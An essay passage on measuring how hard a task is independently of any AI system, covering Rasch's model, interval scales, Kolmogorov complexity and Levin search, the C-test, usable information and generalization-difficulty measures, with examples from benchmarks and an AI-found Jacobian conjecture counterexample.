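# Measuring how hard a task is independently of any particular AI system

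## What a measure of difficulty must do

Task difficulty is a number that expresses how hard a piece of work is. Educational testers have long estimated it for exam questions. AI researchers also want it to help predict which kinds of work AI systems will manage next, and when. They mostly judge AI systems by benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. People informally call a benchmark "hard" when current systems score badly on it.

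If difficulty means the rate at which current systems fail, it changes whenever the systems do. Suppose nine of the ten leading systems fail a task in January and two of ten fail it in December. The task has gone from hard to easy, though the task itself is the same. The failure rate is even less useful for prediction. Two tasks that every system fails today both have a failure rate of 100%, even if one will be solved next spring and the other in ten years. To tell them apart in advance, a measure has to draw on something besides those systems' failures. Researchers have tried four main sources: the length and computing cost of finding a solution, the information a solver lacks at the start, the time a skilled person needs, and the pattern of successes and failures across many solvers.

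### Tasks, solvers and pass marks

A task is a piece of work with instructions, permitted tools and a rule for judging success. A solver is a person or AI system that attempts the task. Difficulty is the number a measure assigns to the task, and ability is the solver's number on the same scale.

A measure of difficulty must specify what score counts as success, because a task has no definite difficulty until that pass mark is set. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015), a formal treatment of tests for people, animals and machines, gives an example from animal research in which an animal must choose which of two panels has fewer dots. Experimenters have given this task to dolphins, sea lions, bears and salamanders, and many count 80% correct as a pass. A program can reach that score without counting the dots. It picks random points on each panel and chooses the panel where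 the smaller share land on dots. With 100 points per panel it scores about 87%, with 50 about 85%, with 10 about 75% and with a single point 57.5%. So 50 points are enough for a pass mark of 80% but 10 are not, while a single point is enough for a pass mark of 55%.

Hernández-Orallo also separates the difficulty of acquiring a skill from the difficulty of using it on one occasion. Learning to add from examples is a different problem from working out 234 + 998 when you can already add. People confuse the two because the same test can be used for both.

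Measuring ability requires similar care. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is evidence of capability only under some theory of what capability is. Nearly all AI benchmarks report a plain average, which rests on the theory that every question is equally informative.

### Ability minus difficulty

The simplest theory that gives tasks and solvers separate numbers is one that Georg Rasch published in 1960:

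log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Here p is the chance of success, and the left-hand side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. A solver of ability 2 attempting a task of difficulty 1 has log-odds of 1, so the odds are about 2.7 to 1 and the chance of success is 73%. If the solver's ability rises to 3, the chance rises to 88%. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the task's difficulty. As Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, this is the Elo formula for rating chess players, with the task as the opponent. One unit of ability or difficulty equals about 174 Elo points.

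Under the model, any solver's results should yield the same distance in difficulty between two tasks. If the same solver of ability 2 attempts a second task, of difficulty 3, its log-odds are 1 on the easier task and −1 on the harder, a gap of 2. A much weaker solver, of ability 0, has log-odds of −1 and −3. The gap is again 2, because ability cancels out in the subtraction. Testers call this property specific objectivity. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which applies the model to a physics test, describes it as a comparison of two items that does not depend on which students answered them. The property holds only to the extent that real results fit the model.

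The subtraction also explains why a raw failure rate can mislead. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, object that it counts how many systems fail a task but ignores how capable they are. If only weak systems have tried one task, only strong systems have tried another, and half of each group failed, the two failure rates are equal even though the second task is harder. When every system has tried every task, the objection mostly no longer applies, because in this simplest model the number of failures then determines the order of the tasks by difficulty.

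Statisticians distinguish ordinal scales, which give only an order, from interval scales, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the gap between first and second place may be one second or one minute. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale. Going from 1 to 2 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 21, but 2 degrees is not twice as hot as 1, because the zero point is a convention. Benchmark percentages seldom form an interval scale. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* points out that a benchmark may contain many tasks of about the same difficulty, so that a ten-point gain on those tasks reflects less progress than a ten-point gain elsewhere. Rasch's units are equal in one definite sense, because each unit multiplies the odds of success by the same factor.

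Lewis accepts that much but raises two doubts. The first is that the S-shaped curve that turns ability minus difficulty into a chance of success is an assumption, and other curves can fit benchmark data equally well while spacing the systems differently. Lewis considers this fairly minor. The more serious doubt is that equal steps in the odds of answering mathematics questions correctly need not be equal steps in mathematical ability. An ordinal scale is enough to judge whether one task is harder than another, but judging whether AI progress is speeding up requires an interval scale.

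### Three grades of independence

A measure can be independent of AI systems in a weak sense, a stronger one and a very strong one.

A measure of difficulty is independent in the weak sense if it does not depend on any one system, and averaging over many systems achieves this. *DARE* (2026), a study of software-repair tasks, defines a task's difficulty as the share of AI agents that fail it. It uses results from 175 agent configurations on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 such tasks. Of these configurations, 125 attempted every task. Adding or dropping one agent in 125 changes a task's failure rate by less than one percentage point. The order of the tasks by difficulty was also similar across different groups of agents. Even so, *DARE* presents its difficulty levels as relative to that population of agents, not as a property of the task alone.

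A measure that is independent of a given population must also give the same number when a quite different group supplies the results. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) notes that testers generally compute an item's difficulty from earlier results on the same population, without any theory of what makes the item hard. Difficulty measured this way can differ between people and machines. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, compared the difficulty that people predicted with the scores of five AI models. Of the tasks rated hard for humans, 76.3% were also hard for the models, as were 57.4% of the medium tasks and 44.4% of the easy ones. Tasks that are harder for people therefore tend to be harder for models, but many tasks that are easy for people are hard for models too. For example, a person can easily close a moving pop-up window, but an agent that sees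 only occasional screenshots cannot do so reliably. The exact percentages are uncertain because the human ratings are predictions and the cut-offs between easy, medium and hard are illustrative. Human time, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task, has a similar limit because it does not depend on any AI system but still depends on a population of people.

Independence in the very strong sense, from all solvers, may be unattainable. For example, suppose an interpreter succeeds at translating a Finnish letter 90% of the time and at repairing a bicycle's gears 10% of the time, while a mechanic has the reverse success rates. In Rasch's model, the repair is about 4.4 units harder than the translation based on the interpreter's results but 4.4 units easier based on the mechanic's, so no pair of difficulties fits both. The model's best compromise gives the tasks equal difficulty and the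 solvers equal ability. It therefore predicts a 50% success rate in all four cases, which is wrong by 40 percentage points each time.

*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) concludes from cases of this kind that there is no universal definition of difficulty and that a valid measure must be specific to an agent. Its examples include agents that do well within one range of a difficulty parameter and worse both above and below it. One can resist this conclusion by defining difficulty without reference to anyone's results, as Hernández-Orallo does when he defines it by the minimum resources an acceptable solution requires. The translation and the repair then each have a difficulty that is the same whoever attempts them, but this does not help predict that the interpreter will fail at the repair. A measure may be independent of all solvers and still predict none of their results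 well, and the dispute is largely about whether a measure of difficulty is meant to be independent of solvers or to predict how they will do.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often real solvers differ in which tasks are harder for them. Current AI systems differ less than the interpreter and the mechanic. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one general dimension dominates results on 39 benchmarks, with a smaller second dimension in the remaining variation. But that analysis uses scores for whole benchmarks, and averaging can hide differences on single tasks. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term to Rasch's model because language models differ systematically in which questions are easier for them.

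FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems in tiers of difficulty. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* gives rough figures showing that Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved about 40% of the problems in the first three tiers and 20% in the fourth, while Gemini 3 Pro solved about 60% and 5%. Both systems did worse on the fourth tier, but the log-odds of success fell by about 1 unit for Flash and more than 3 for Pro. If the two systems shared a scale of difficulty, these drops would be roughly equal. Wording can also disturb the scale. Jo and Wilson point out that AI systems make systematic errors in response to rephrasings, distractors and formatting, whereas the standard models treat such errors as random noise.

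### Five requirements

A difficulty scale used to forecast AI progress must be measurable in advance, interpretable, stable in its trend and sufficient. Comparing results across benchmarks and years also requires a way to link results from different tests.

A measure of difficulty must be able to rate a task before any AI system can do it. Estimates based on success and failure struggle with this because, when every solver fails a task, Rasch's model fits the data better the higher the difficulty is set, without limit. A commenter on the essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* observes that Elo ratings for puzzles have the same problem, since the results put no upper limit on the difficulty of a puzzle that everybody fails. Timing people avoids this problem as long as they can do the task and someone will pay them to be timed, which becomes harder to arrange as tasks get longer.

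An interpretable scale lets a reader look at a piece of work that nobody has tested and guess roughly where it falls. Most people can do that with "two hours for an experienced programmer" but not with a bare index number. Lewis recalls that Epoch AI's capability index first put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2.7 and later at 150, though only the convention for the scale had changed. Familiar units explain much of the attention to the time horizon, which is the time humans take on tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. But familiar units can also mislead. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, and *The “Length” of “Horizons”* asks whether Amundsen's feat was therefore three-fifths as hard. Years have equal units and a true zero, but it doesn't follow that the difficulty of what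 people do in them does too.

Stability means that abilities follow a regular trend over time, which a forecaster needs in order to extend the trend. A designer cannot build this regularity into the measure. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress that the calculation of time horizons does not use the release dates of AI systems, so the steady growth on the chart is a finding. Changes in the tests can also bend a trend. Lewis warns that when an index adds many difficult coding benchmarks, a system that is especially good at coding will rise above the old trend line partly because of those additions.

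A measure is sufficient if, once its value is known, other features of the task explain little about who succeeds. As a formula, difficulty = f(measure) + a small error, where difficulty is what solvers' results would later reveal. One can test this by collecting tasks with the same value, say two hours of human time, and sorting them by another feature, such as whether the instructions are precise or vague. If AI systems succeed equally often on both kinds, that feature adds nothing; if they do much better on the precise ones, human time is not sufficient. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark labels each freelance programming job with the sum a client paid. These prices are easy to record and understand, but they correlate only weakly with difficulty, so price is not sufficient. Because difficulty is defined by solvers' results, sufficiency always depends on which solvers are considered, and a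 measure that was sufficient for the systems of 2024 may not be for those of 2027.

Linking uses shared tasks or solvers to place results from different tests on one scale. Suppose system X scores 50% on an old test and 27% on a new one, and system Y has taken only the new one and scores 50%. If the tasks within each test are equally difficult, X's results put the new test one unit above the old, so Y is one unit more able than X. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this for many systems and benchmarks at once, with an extra number for each benchmark to allow for the spread of difficulty among its tasks. They assume that a single number can capture a system's capabilities, though they acknowledge that it cannot. Nguyen and Fithian observe that the resulting index can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie ability to an outside quantity such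 as human time, but this also makes the index harder to interpret. Linking also depends on overlap between the tests. If X had taken only the old test, the two scores of 50% would not show which system was more able.

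## Difficulty as the length and cost of finding a solution

One can rate a task's difficulty by examining its solutions, without using anyone's results on it. Computer scientists have long measured difficulty as the number of steps a blind search through all possible solutions would take to find one that works. The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics in which solutions are treated as computer programs and their length is measured in bits.

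### Program length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million alternating ones and zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it by repeating "10" half a million times. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints it can be much shorter than the record itself.

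Program length depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for prime numbers, a list of primes takes very little code. The invariance theorem limits how much this can matter. Suppose someone writes an interpreter in language A, meaning a program that runs programs written in language B, and the interpreter is 5,000 bits long. Then any string with a B program of n bits has an A program of at most n + 5,000 bits, made of the interpreter followed by the B program. The same argument works in the other direction. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, write the result as

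|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c(A, B)

where K_A(x) is the complexity of the string x in language A, and the constant c depends on the two languages but not on x.

Length alone is a poor measure of difficulty. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* gives the example of random strings, which are as complex as strings can be but contain no pattern to find. Length also ignores running time. A program that tries every combination until a safe opens is very short but may run for centuries.

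### Adding running time

The mathematician Leonid Levin proposed a measure that counts both length and time:

Kt(x) = the minimum, over all programs that produce x, of (length in bits + log₂ of running time in steps)

Kt adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, and takes the lowest total among programs that produce the right output. Suppose a 40-bit program produces the right output in 2^20 steps, or about a million, for a total of 40 + 20 = 60. A 30-bit program also works but takes 2^40 steps, so its total is 70. If no other program has a lower total, Kt is 60, whereas Kolmogorov complexity depends on the 30-bit program because it is shorter. Kt counts running time in steps of computation, not seconds, so a faster computer does not change it.

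The logarithm makes program length and running time comparable. Adding one bit of length doubles the number of programs to try, and doubling the running time doubles the time spent on each one, so either change makes the search take about twice as long.

### Levin search, step by step

Levin's method searches for a solution in phases and gives each program a limited number of steps per phase. Without this limit, a search that ran each program to completion, from shortest to longest, would soon get stuck on one that never finishes. *Stochastic Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) describes a version in which phase i runs every program of up to i bits, and a program of L bits gets 2^(i − L) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 2^7 = 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. In phase 11, these allowances double and the 11-bit programs get their first step. The search checks each output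 and stops when one solves the task.

The 40-bit program in the example needs 2^20 steps. In phase i it can run for 2^(i − 40) steps, so it first gets enough steps in phase 60, and its Kt is 60.

In phase i, each program of length L gets 2^(i − L) steps. There are at most 2^L such programs, so the programs of any one length use at most 2^i steps in total. All lengths together also use at most 2^i steps, because the standard way of coding programs limits their number by forbidding any program from being the beginning of another. Phases 1 to 60 therefore take at most 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2^60 steps, which is just under 2^61. So the search takes 2^Kt steps, to within a factor of about two. At a billion steps per second, 2^60 steps take about 37 years.

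This measure of difficulty differs from what computer scientists usually call computational complexity, which is how fast running time grows as the input gets larger. Hernández-Orallo illustrates the difference with sorting, where discovering a method that sorts lists is a separate problem from working out how many steps a method needs to sort a million names. A task can be easy to solve even though its solution is slow to run. For example, a 20-bit program that takes 2^30 steps has a total of 50 (20 + 30), while a 60-bit program that finishes in 2^5 steps has a total of 65 (60 + 5).

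### Prior knowledge changes the number

Now suppose that calling a function from a software library shortens the solution from 40 bits to 15. The solution still takes 2^20 steps to run, so its Kt is 35. The number of search steps falls by a factor of 2^25, or about 34 million. At a billion steps per second, the search takes 34 seconds instead of 37 years.

The task is the same in both cases, but the solver starts with more knowledge in one of them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, point out that measuring complexity relative to a body of background knowledge, such as Wikipedia, can account for this. The length of a solution is then the number of bits needed beyond that knowledge.

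More knowledge does not always help a blind search. If a library contains 1,024 equally likely functions, each call needs 10 bits to specify the function, so irrelevant functions lengthen every program. *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models* describes a system for continuing number series that considers only computations within the limits of a simple model of human thinking. It solved 28 of the 38 number series in an IQ test, which is above the human average. The mathematical packages Maple and Mathematica solved 9 each and WolframAlpha solved 12, although they contain far more mathematics, so knowing what kinds of patterns people put in IQ tests apparently helped more than knowing a lot of algebra.

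### The C-test

In the late 1990s Hernández-Orallo used Kt to build an intelligence test, the C-test, in which the solver must continue a series of letters. One item of difficulty 9 begins a, d, g, j and continues with m, because each letter is three places after the one before. An item of difficulty 12 begins a, a, z, c, y, e, x and continues with g, because it alternates between a series running backwards (a, z, y, x) and one running forwards in steps of two (a, c, e, g).

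Hernández-Orallo used a computer to generate letter series of increasing Kt. Any series can be continued in many ways, so he kept only series whose simplest pattern was clearly simpler than any other that fitted every letter. This made the answers less ambiguous and reduced the influence of the choice of programming language. The test used several randomly chosen series at each level of difficulty. A solver's score was the sum of its success rates at each level, with the option of giving harder levels more weight.

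Hernández-Orallo (2014) reports in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* that people's success rate on the test fell as difficulty rose from 7 to 14, and that their scores correlated strongly with their results on a standard IQ test. He calls the findings preliminary, and they concern one narrow kind of puzzle. But the difficulty numbers roughly predicted how people would do, even though the formula that produced them used no test results. In 2007 Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test.

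Hernández-Orallo had hoped to give the test to machines as well. Then Sanghi and Dowe (2003) wrote a simple program that did reasonably well on some IQ tests. According to *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012), the program worked because most IQ questions follow one of a few formats, and it had routines for several of them. In Levin's terms, these routines were a library that made the remaining search short. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that C-tests could not measure the whole of intelligence either.

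### Tasks with scores and chance

In the C-test, the task and its solution are the same program, which generates the series, but in most tasks they differ. A computer game might simulate an entire city and still be easy because pressing one button always wins. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, therefore bases difficulty on the policy, the rule the solver acts by, rather than on the complexity of the task's environment. A policy is acceptable if its expected score reaches a chosen pass mark, and in the simplest version, a task's difficulty is the length of its shortest acceptable policy.

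This version guarantees that an agent whose program is 80 bits long will fail every task of difficulty above 80, because if it succeeded, its program would be an acceptable policy of only 80 bits. The guarantee has little practical use for current AI. A language model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, is a program of 1.6 trillion bits, so the guarantee covers only tasks of difficulty above 1.6 trillion. The guarantee also no longer holds once difficulty includes running time, since a short program may succeed at a very difficult task by running for very many steps.

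Chance adds another cost. If a policy's score varies from trial to trial, one success proves little, and the search must repeat the trial until it is confident that the policy is acceptable. Hernández-Orallo adds this to the total. The difficulty of a task becomes the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find an acceptable policy and verify it:

difficulty = the minimum, over acceptable policies, of (length + log₂ of steps per trial + log₂ of trials needed)

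The number of trials needed to verify a policy is roughly z² × variance / margin², where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the variance is that of the policy's scores, and the margin is the distance between its average score and the pass mark. For example, when the task is to choose the panel with fewer dots and the pass mark is 80%, a program that samples 50 points on each panel is right about 85% of the time. Its margin is 5 percentage points, so it needs about 196 trials. A program that samples 100 points on each panel is right about 87% of the time and needs only about 89 trials. The second program takes about twice as many steps per trial but needs fewer than half as many trials, so verifying either program takes nearly the same total number of steps.

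Feedback during a task can reduce its difficulty. A policy may be a method of learning, such as copying what others did or generalising from examples. Hernández-Orallo notes that finding such a policy can take fewer steps than finding the finished skill directly.

The definition works poorly for single questions, which make up most benchmarks, because the shortest solution to one question may be a program that prints the answer. Looking for regularity in the question doesn't solve this. Dividing 13,528 by itself is easy for anyone who knows the shortcut, but raising 13,528 to the power 13,528 has the same regularity and is no easier than other powers of that size. Hernández-Orallo rates a question relative to the wider task it belongs to. For each pass mark on the whole task, he considers only the policies that reach it and take the least effort to find. The question's difficulty is the least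 effort needed to find one of these policies that answers it correctly. A program that stored the answer to one division would not qualify if it failed nearly all the others.

### A counterexample that is easy to check

Finding a solution can take far more work than checking it. An example from July 2026 concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed in 1939. The conjecture is about maps, in any number of dimensions, that use polynomial formulas to move each point, such as (x, y, z), to a new point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) states the conjecture that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. This would mean that no two points could end up in the same place.

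Claude Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, found a map that violates this. With u as shorthand for 1 + xy, and w for u²z + (3u + 1)y², the map moves (x, y, z) to the point (P, Q, R), where:

P = uw

Q = y + 3xw

R = x(2 − 3xy − x²z)

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, which algebra software can confirm almost instantly. Yet the points (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) both map to (0, 2, 0), which a reader can check by hand. Tao remarks that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute-force search.

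A rough calculation supports the remark. Written out without u and w, the three formulas contain about 60 symbols. With an alphabet of 16 symbols, each symbol takes 4 bits, so the formulas take about 240 bits. A search through all formulas in order of length might have to try 2^240 of them, or about 10^72. If checking each one takes 2^30 steps, the search could take 2^270 steps. This gives a total difficulty of 270, of which checking contributes only 30. Hernández-Orallo suggested in 2015 that a test could stop at a difficulty of 200, because searching through policies of that length is already very demanding.

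According to the Chinese news site 观察者网, in *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge gave Claude Fable the problem on 19 July and announced the counterexample the next day, so the model did not need anything like 2^270 steps. The figure of 270 applies to a solver that knows only how to write down formulas. For a solver with the model's knowledge of mathematics, the route must have been far shorter, but nobody knows how to calculate how much shorter.

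### Can anyone compute these numbers?

No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Someone may find a 50-bit program that prints a string, but to prove that it is the shortest, they must rule out every shorter program. Some of those will not have finished when checked, and no method can always determine whether a program will ever finish.

Defenders of the approach reply that Kt avoids this problem. A program that has not finished after 2^60 steps cannot have a total below 60, so a search for totals below 60 can abandon it. Kt is therefore computable for a task with a reliable check. But the obvious way to find its exact value is Levin search, which takes about 2^Kt steps, and anyone with enough compute to run it can solve the task by brute force. For harder tasks, a known solution gives an upper limit on Kt, as the formulas did for the Jacobian conjecture. But nobody could have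 calculated that limit before July 2026, and forecasters mostly care about unsolved tasks.

Another reply is to approximate. *SuperARC*, a test for AI systems published in 2026 by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, uses estimates made by running a very large number of small programs. A string counts as simple if many of the programs print it. The method handles short strings directly and splits longer ones into blocks. It gives usable numbers for sequences of digits but offers no obvious way to rate the difficulty of repairing a software bug.

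### The choice of machine

The invariance theorem gives stability only for long programs, and Hernández-Orallo accepts that it does not when complexity is very small. The two letter series above differ in difficulty by 3 bits, while the constant for a pair of programming languages may be hundreds or thousands of bits, so the theorem allows a change of language to reverse their order. Adding a constant to the program's length also multiplies the search time, so 100 extra bits make the search 2^100 times as long.

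Legg and Hutter note that Kt keeps the invariance property only if the machines can simulate each other in linear time, meaning that the simulation slows every program by at most a fixed factor. If one machine needs 8 steps for each step of the other, the slowdown adds at most 3 bits to Kt. If the simulation instead squares the number of steps, a program that took 2^20 steps takes 2^40, which adds 20 bits. The increase then grows with running time, so no constant bounds it for all programs.

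Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that the C-test's rule against rival patterns minimised the problem without completely solving it. Another response is to choose a machine that resembles the solver, as *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models* does for people. This makes the difficulty values more relevant to that solver but less independent of it. A machine chosen to resemble a language model, for example, would give difficulties for language models. Measures of usable information also depend on the solver by design, because they count only the information that a given kind of solver can extract.

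### Tasks with no list of solutions

Levin search needs a list of candidate solutions and a practical way to test each one. Negotiating a lease arguably has such a list, since any way of negotiating could in principle be written as a program, but it has no practical test because each candidate must be tried in the real world. If the solution is 15 bits long, there are up to about 33,000 candidates of that length, and trying them all at one week per negotiation would take about 630 years. The landlord would also remember earlier attempts, which could affect the results of later ones.

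Practical tasks also often have many acceptable solutions, and Kt depends only on the one with the lowest score. Suppose exactly one 40-bit program solves task A, while 1,024 different 40-bit programs solve task B, and all take equally long to run. If no shorter program works, the two tasks have the same Kt, but someone who tried 40-bit programs at random would solve B about 1,000 times sooner on average. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* accounts for this by considering the whole range of policies and counting a task as easy if many simple ones do well. That seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "easy", but it requires testing a large sample of policies instead of finding one. Measuring human time requires no list of candidate solutions, because the people doing the task search for a solution themselves.

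### Evidence from AI systems

Most of the direct evidence that these measures predict AI performance comes from number sequences. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues asked AI models to continue sequences from three groups of increasing complexity. As complexity rose, the predictions became less accurate and needed more corrections to match the right answer. The researchers also asked language models to write a formula or program to produce each sequence. For more complex sequences, the answers were longer and harder to compress, and some simply contained the sequence itself.

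These results fit the theory but also fit simpler explanations. The researchers chose the groups so that complexity increased by every measure they used, including ordinary statistical ones. The experiment therefore cannot show that program length predicts failure better than a simple measure of how irregular the digits look. The language models, which include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old by the standards of late 2026.

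A test on binary sequences comes closer to distinguishing between the explanations. It included sequences with a short recursive description, and three time-series forecasting models had to predict the last digit. Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached the 50% expected from guessing, so a short description did not make these sequences easy for those two models. The digits of pi are a more familiar example. They look random, and standard compression software finds no pattern in them, but a short program prints them. A solver can continue the sequence at once if it recognises pi, but otherwise has to guess.

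## Difficulty as missing information

A solver that recognises the digits of pi has information that other solvers lack, and this information can be measured in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and ten bits are enough for 1,024. A solver that assigns probability p to the right answer lacks −log₂ p bits, which is one bit at a probability of one half and two bits at one quarter. Kolmogorov complexity is also measured in bits, but it measures the whole solution, including any part the solver already knows.

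Researchers have measured missing information in bits, using a model's predictions, the assumptions a learner needs besides its data, or the help a human expert gives.

### Usable information

Suppose a program must tell from the text of a film review whether the reviewer liked the film. Encrypting the reviews makes this much harder but doesn't change the amount of information they contain by Shannon's standard measure, which assumes a reader with unlimited computing power who can always break the code. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead count only the information that a given kind of reader can extract. By their measure, decrypting a review creates usable information, though it adds none in Shannon's sense.

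Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, turned this into a measure of difficulty. They choose a family of models, called V, such as every version of Google's language model BERT that further training can produce. They then train two copies. One copy sees questions with their answers, while the other sees blanks with the same answers, so it can learn only how common each answer is. For a new question, the usable information is

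log₂(probability of the right answer, given the question) − log₂(probability of the right answer, given a blank)

and a lower value means a harder question. With two equally likely answers, the copy that saw blanks gives each a probability of 0.5, so the second term adds 1 bit. If the other copy gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the result is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 bits. At 0.5 it is zero, and at 0.3 it is 1 − 1.74 = −0.74 bits, which means that the model would have done better to ignore the question. The average over all questions rates the dataset.

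Subtracting the blank-question term corrects for guessing. If 90% of the answers in a dataset are "no", a model that always answers "no" is 90% accurate but has extracted no usable information from the questions.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tried the measure on three language datasets, including SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither, and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. BERT started to answer incorrectly at about 0.5 bits on all three, even though the number of possible answers differs. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which uses the same framework, calls this common scale the framework's key strength.

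Low values can also reveal errors in a test. CoLA labels "Cynthia chewed." as ungrammatical, and the sentence scored −3.5 bits for BERT, but the researchers judged that the label was wrong. SNLI is easier than it looks, because BERT hardly needed word order on pairs where one sentence follows from the other. It extracted an average of 1.19 bits from the original text of these pairs and 1.13 bits when the words were in random order.

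All these numbers depend on the family of models. Encrypted reviews contain almost no usable information for a family that cannot decrypt them and up to one bit for a family that can. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the framework to the internal representations of AI models and gives a less extreme case, in which a representation may contain the answer in a form that a simple linear predictor cannot extract. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that difficulty estimates from four language models largely agreed on SNLI questions, with correlations above 0.80, but agreed less on CoLA, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.65. The four models had similar sizes and designs, so this was a lenient test of agreement between models.

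Their values also agreed with human judgments of difficulty, but that may not extend to other subjects. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) compared difficulty metrics taken from language models with difficulty scores that people had assigned to mathematics problems. The metrics aligned poorly with the human scores, though the human scores strongly predicted how well people did.

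The measure's main weakness for forecasting is that it needs models that can already extract some usable information. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement on CoLA to its lower usable information, which makes the estimates noisier, and they expect no agreement on a dataset with none. Tasks far beyond current models would therefore all score near zero, and their order would be meaningless. The measure also needs a probability for each possible answer, and the researchers left open-ended writing to future work.

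Near the limit of what models can do, usable information, measured in bits, may be more informative than accuracy. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained their models for too long, usable information fell to its lowest point while accuracy slipped only slightly, because the models assigned lower probability to right answers well before they switched to wrong ones. If the same happens in reverse as models improve, usable information would rise before accuracy does.

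### Chollet's generalization difficulty

Another way to measure missing information is by how far a solver must go beyond its training. The AI researcher François Chollet made this part of a definition of intelligence in 2019, and ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests based on Chollet's work, still uses it. The definition describes intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and the "generalization difficulty" of the tasks.

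*Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) explains Chollet's generalization difficulty as the amount of editing needed to turn the shortest program that works in training into one that works in the test. Suppose every training example gives a list of positive numbers and their total. The shortest program that fits is sum(x). If the test also contains negative numbers, and the right answer ignores their minus signs, the program has to become sum(abs(x)), and the difficulty depends on the size of that edit. If the test contains only positive numbers, the program works unchanged and the difficulty is zero. A task that needs a program a thousand times longer would also have a difficulty of zero if the training examples already required all of that program.

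The definition relies on shortest programs, which no general method can find. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* therefore substitutes a formula that compares a task with the training set and gives zero if the task already appears there. Work on ARC, Chollet's set of visual puzzles, has focused more on the efficiency of solvers. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. This supports Chollet's point that accuracy alone is a poor measure of intelligence, but it doesn't show how difficult any puzzle is.

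### Counting the assumptions a learner needs

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, also measure what a solver needs beyond its training data, but they count possible rules instead of edits. Many rules fit any set of examples and disagree about new cases. To choose among them, a learner needs assumptions, which machine-learning researchers call inductive biases. Difficulty is the amount of information those assumptions must supply:

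difficulty = −log₂(share of the rules fitting the training data that also work on new cases)

A rule "works" if its error on new cases is below a chosen threshold. If 1,024 equally likely rules fit the data and only one works, the difficulty is 10 bits. If four work, it is 8 bits. If only one works but further examples rule out 768 of the others, 256 rules remain and the difficulty is again 8 bits.

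Nobody can list every rule for recognising photographs, so Boopathy and colleagues approximate. They treat each class of images as points on a sphere, with one dimension for each independent way the images vary. They then consider all functions on those spheres that change little over distances smaller than the gap between classes. To estimate the number of bits, they take the count of numbers needed to specify such a function, subtract the count that the training data fix, and multiply the result by a factor that depends mainly on the precision required.

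The number of dimensions affects difficulty most. Describing a function on a grid with 10 points per dimension takes 1,000 values in three dimensions. Doubling the points per dimension to 20 raises this to 8,000, while doubling the number of dimensions to six instead raises it to a million. Boopathy and colleagues' measure grows similarly. Extra training examples reduce it only slightly, because each one constrains the function only near one point.

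The measure ranked the standard image benchmarks as most researchers would. MNIST (handwritten digits) was easiest, followed by CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and then ImageNet (photographs in a thousand categories), at about 10^41 bits. The measure rated Omniglot, a simple-looking task, far harder, at about 10^145 bits. In Omniglot, the solver sees one example of each of 20 handwritten characters and must then recognise new examples of them. The measure rates this as harder because the solver has to learn a rule that takes a whole set of images and produces a way to classify others, which involves many more dimensions. Boopathy and colleagues call the result counter-intuitive but recommend such tasks to anyone who wants a hard benchmark.

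### How model-agnostic is it?

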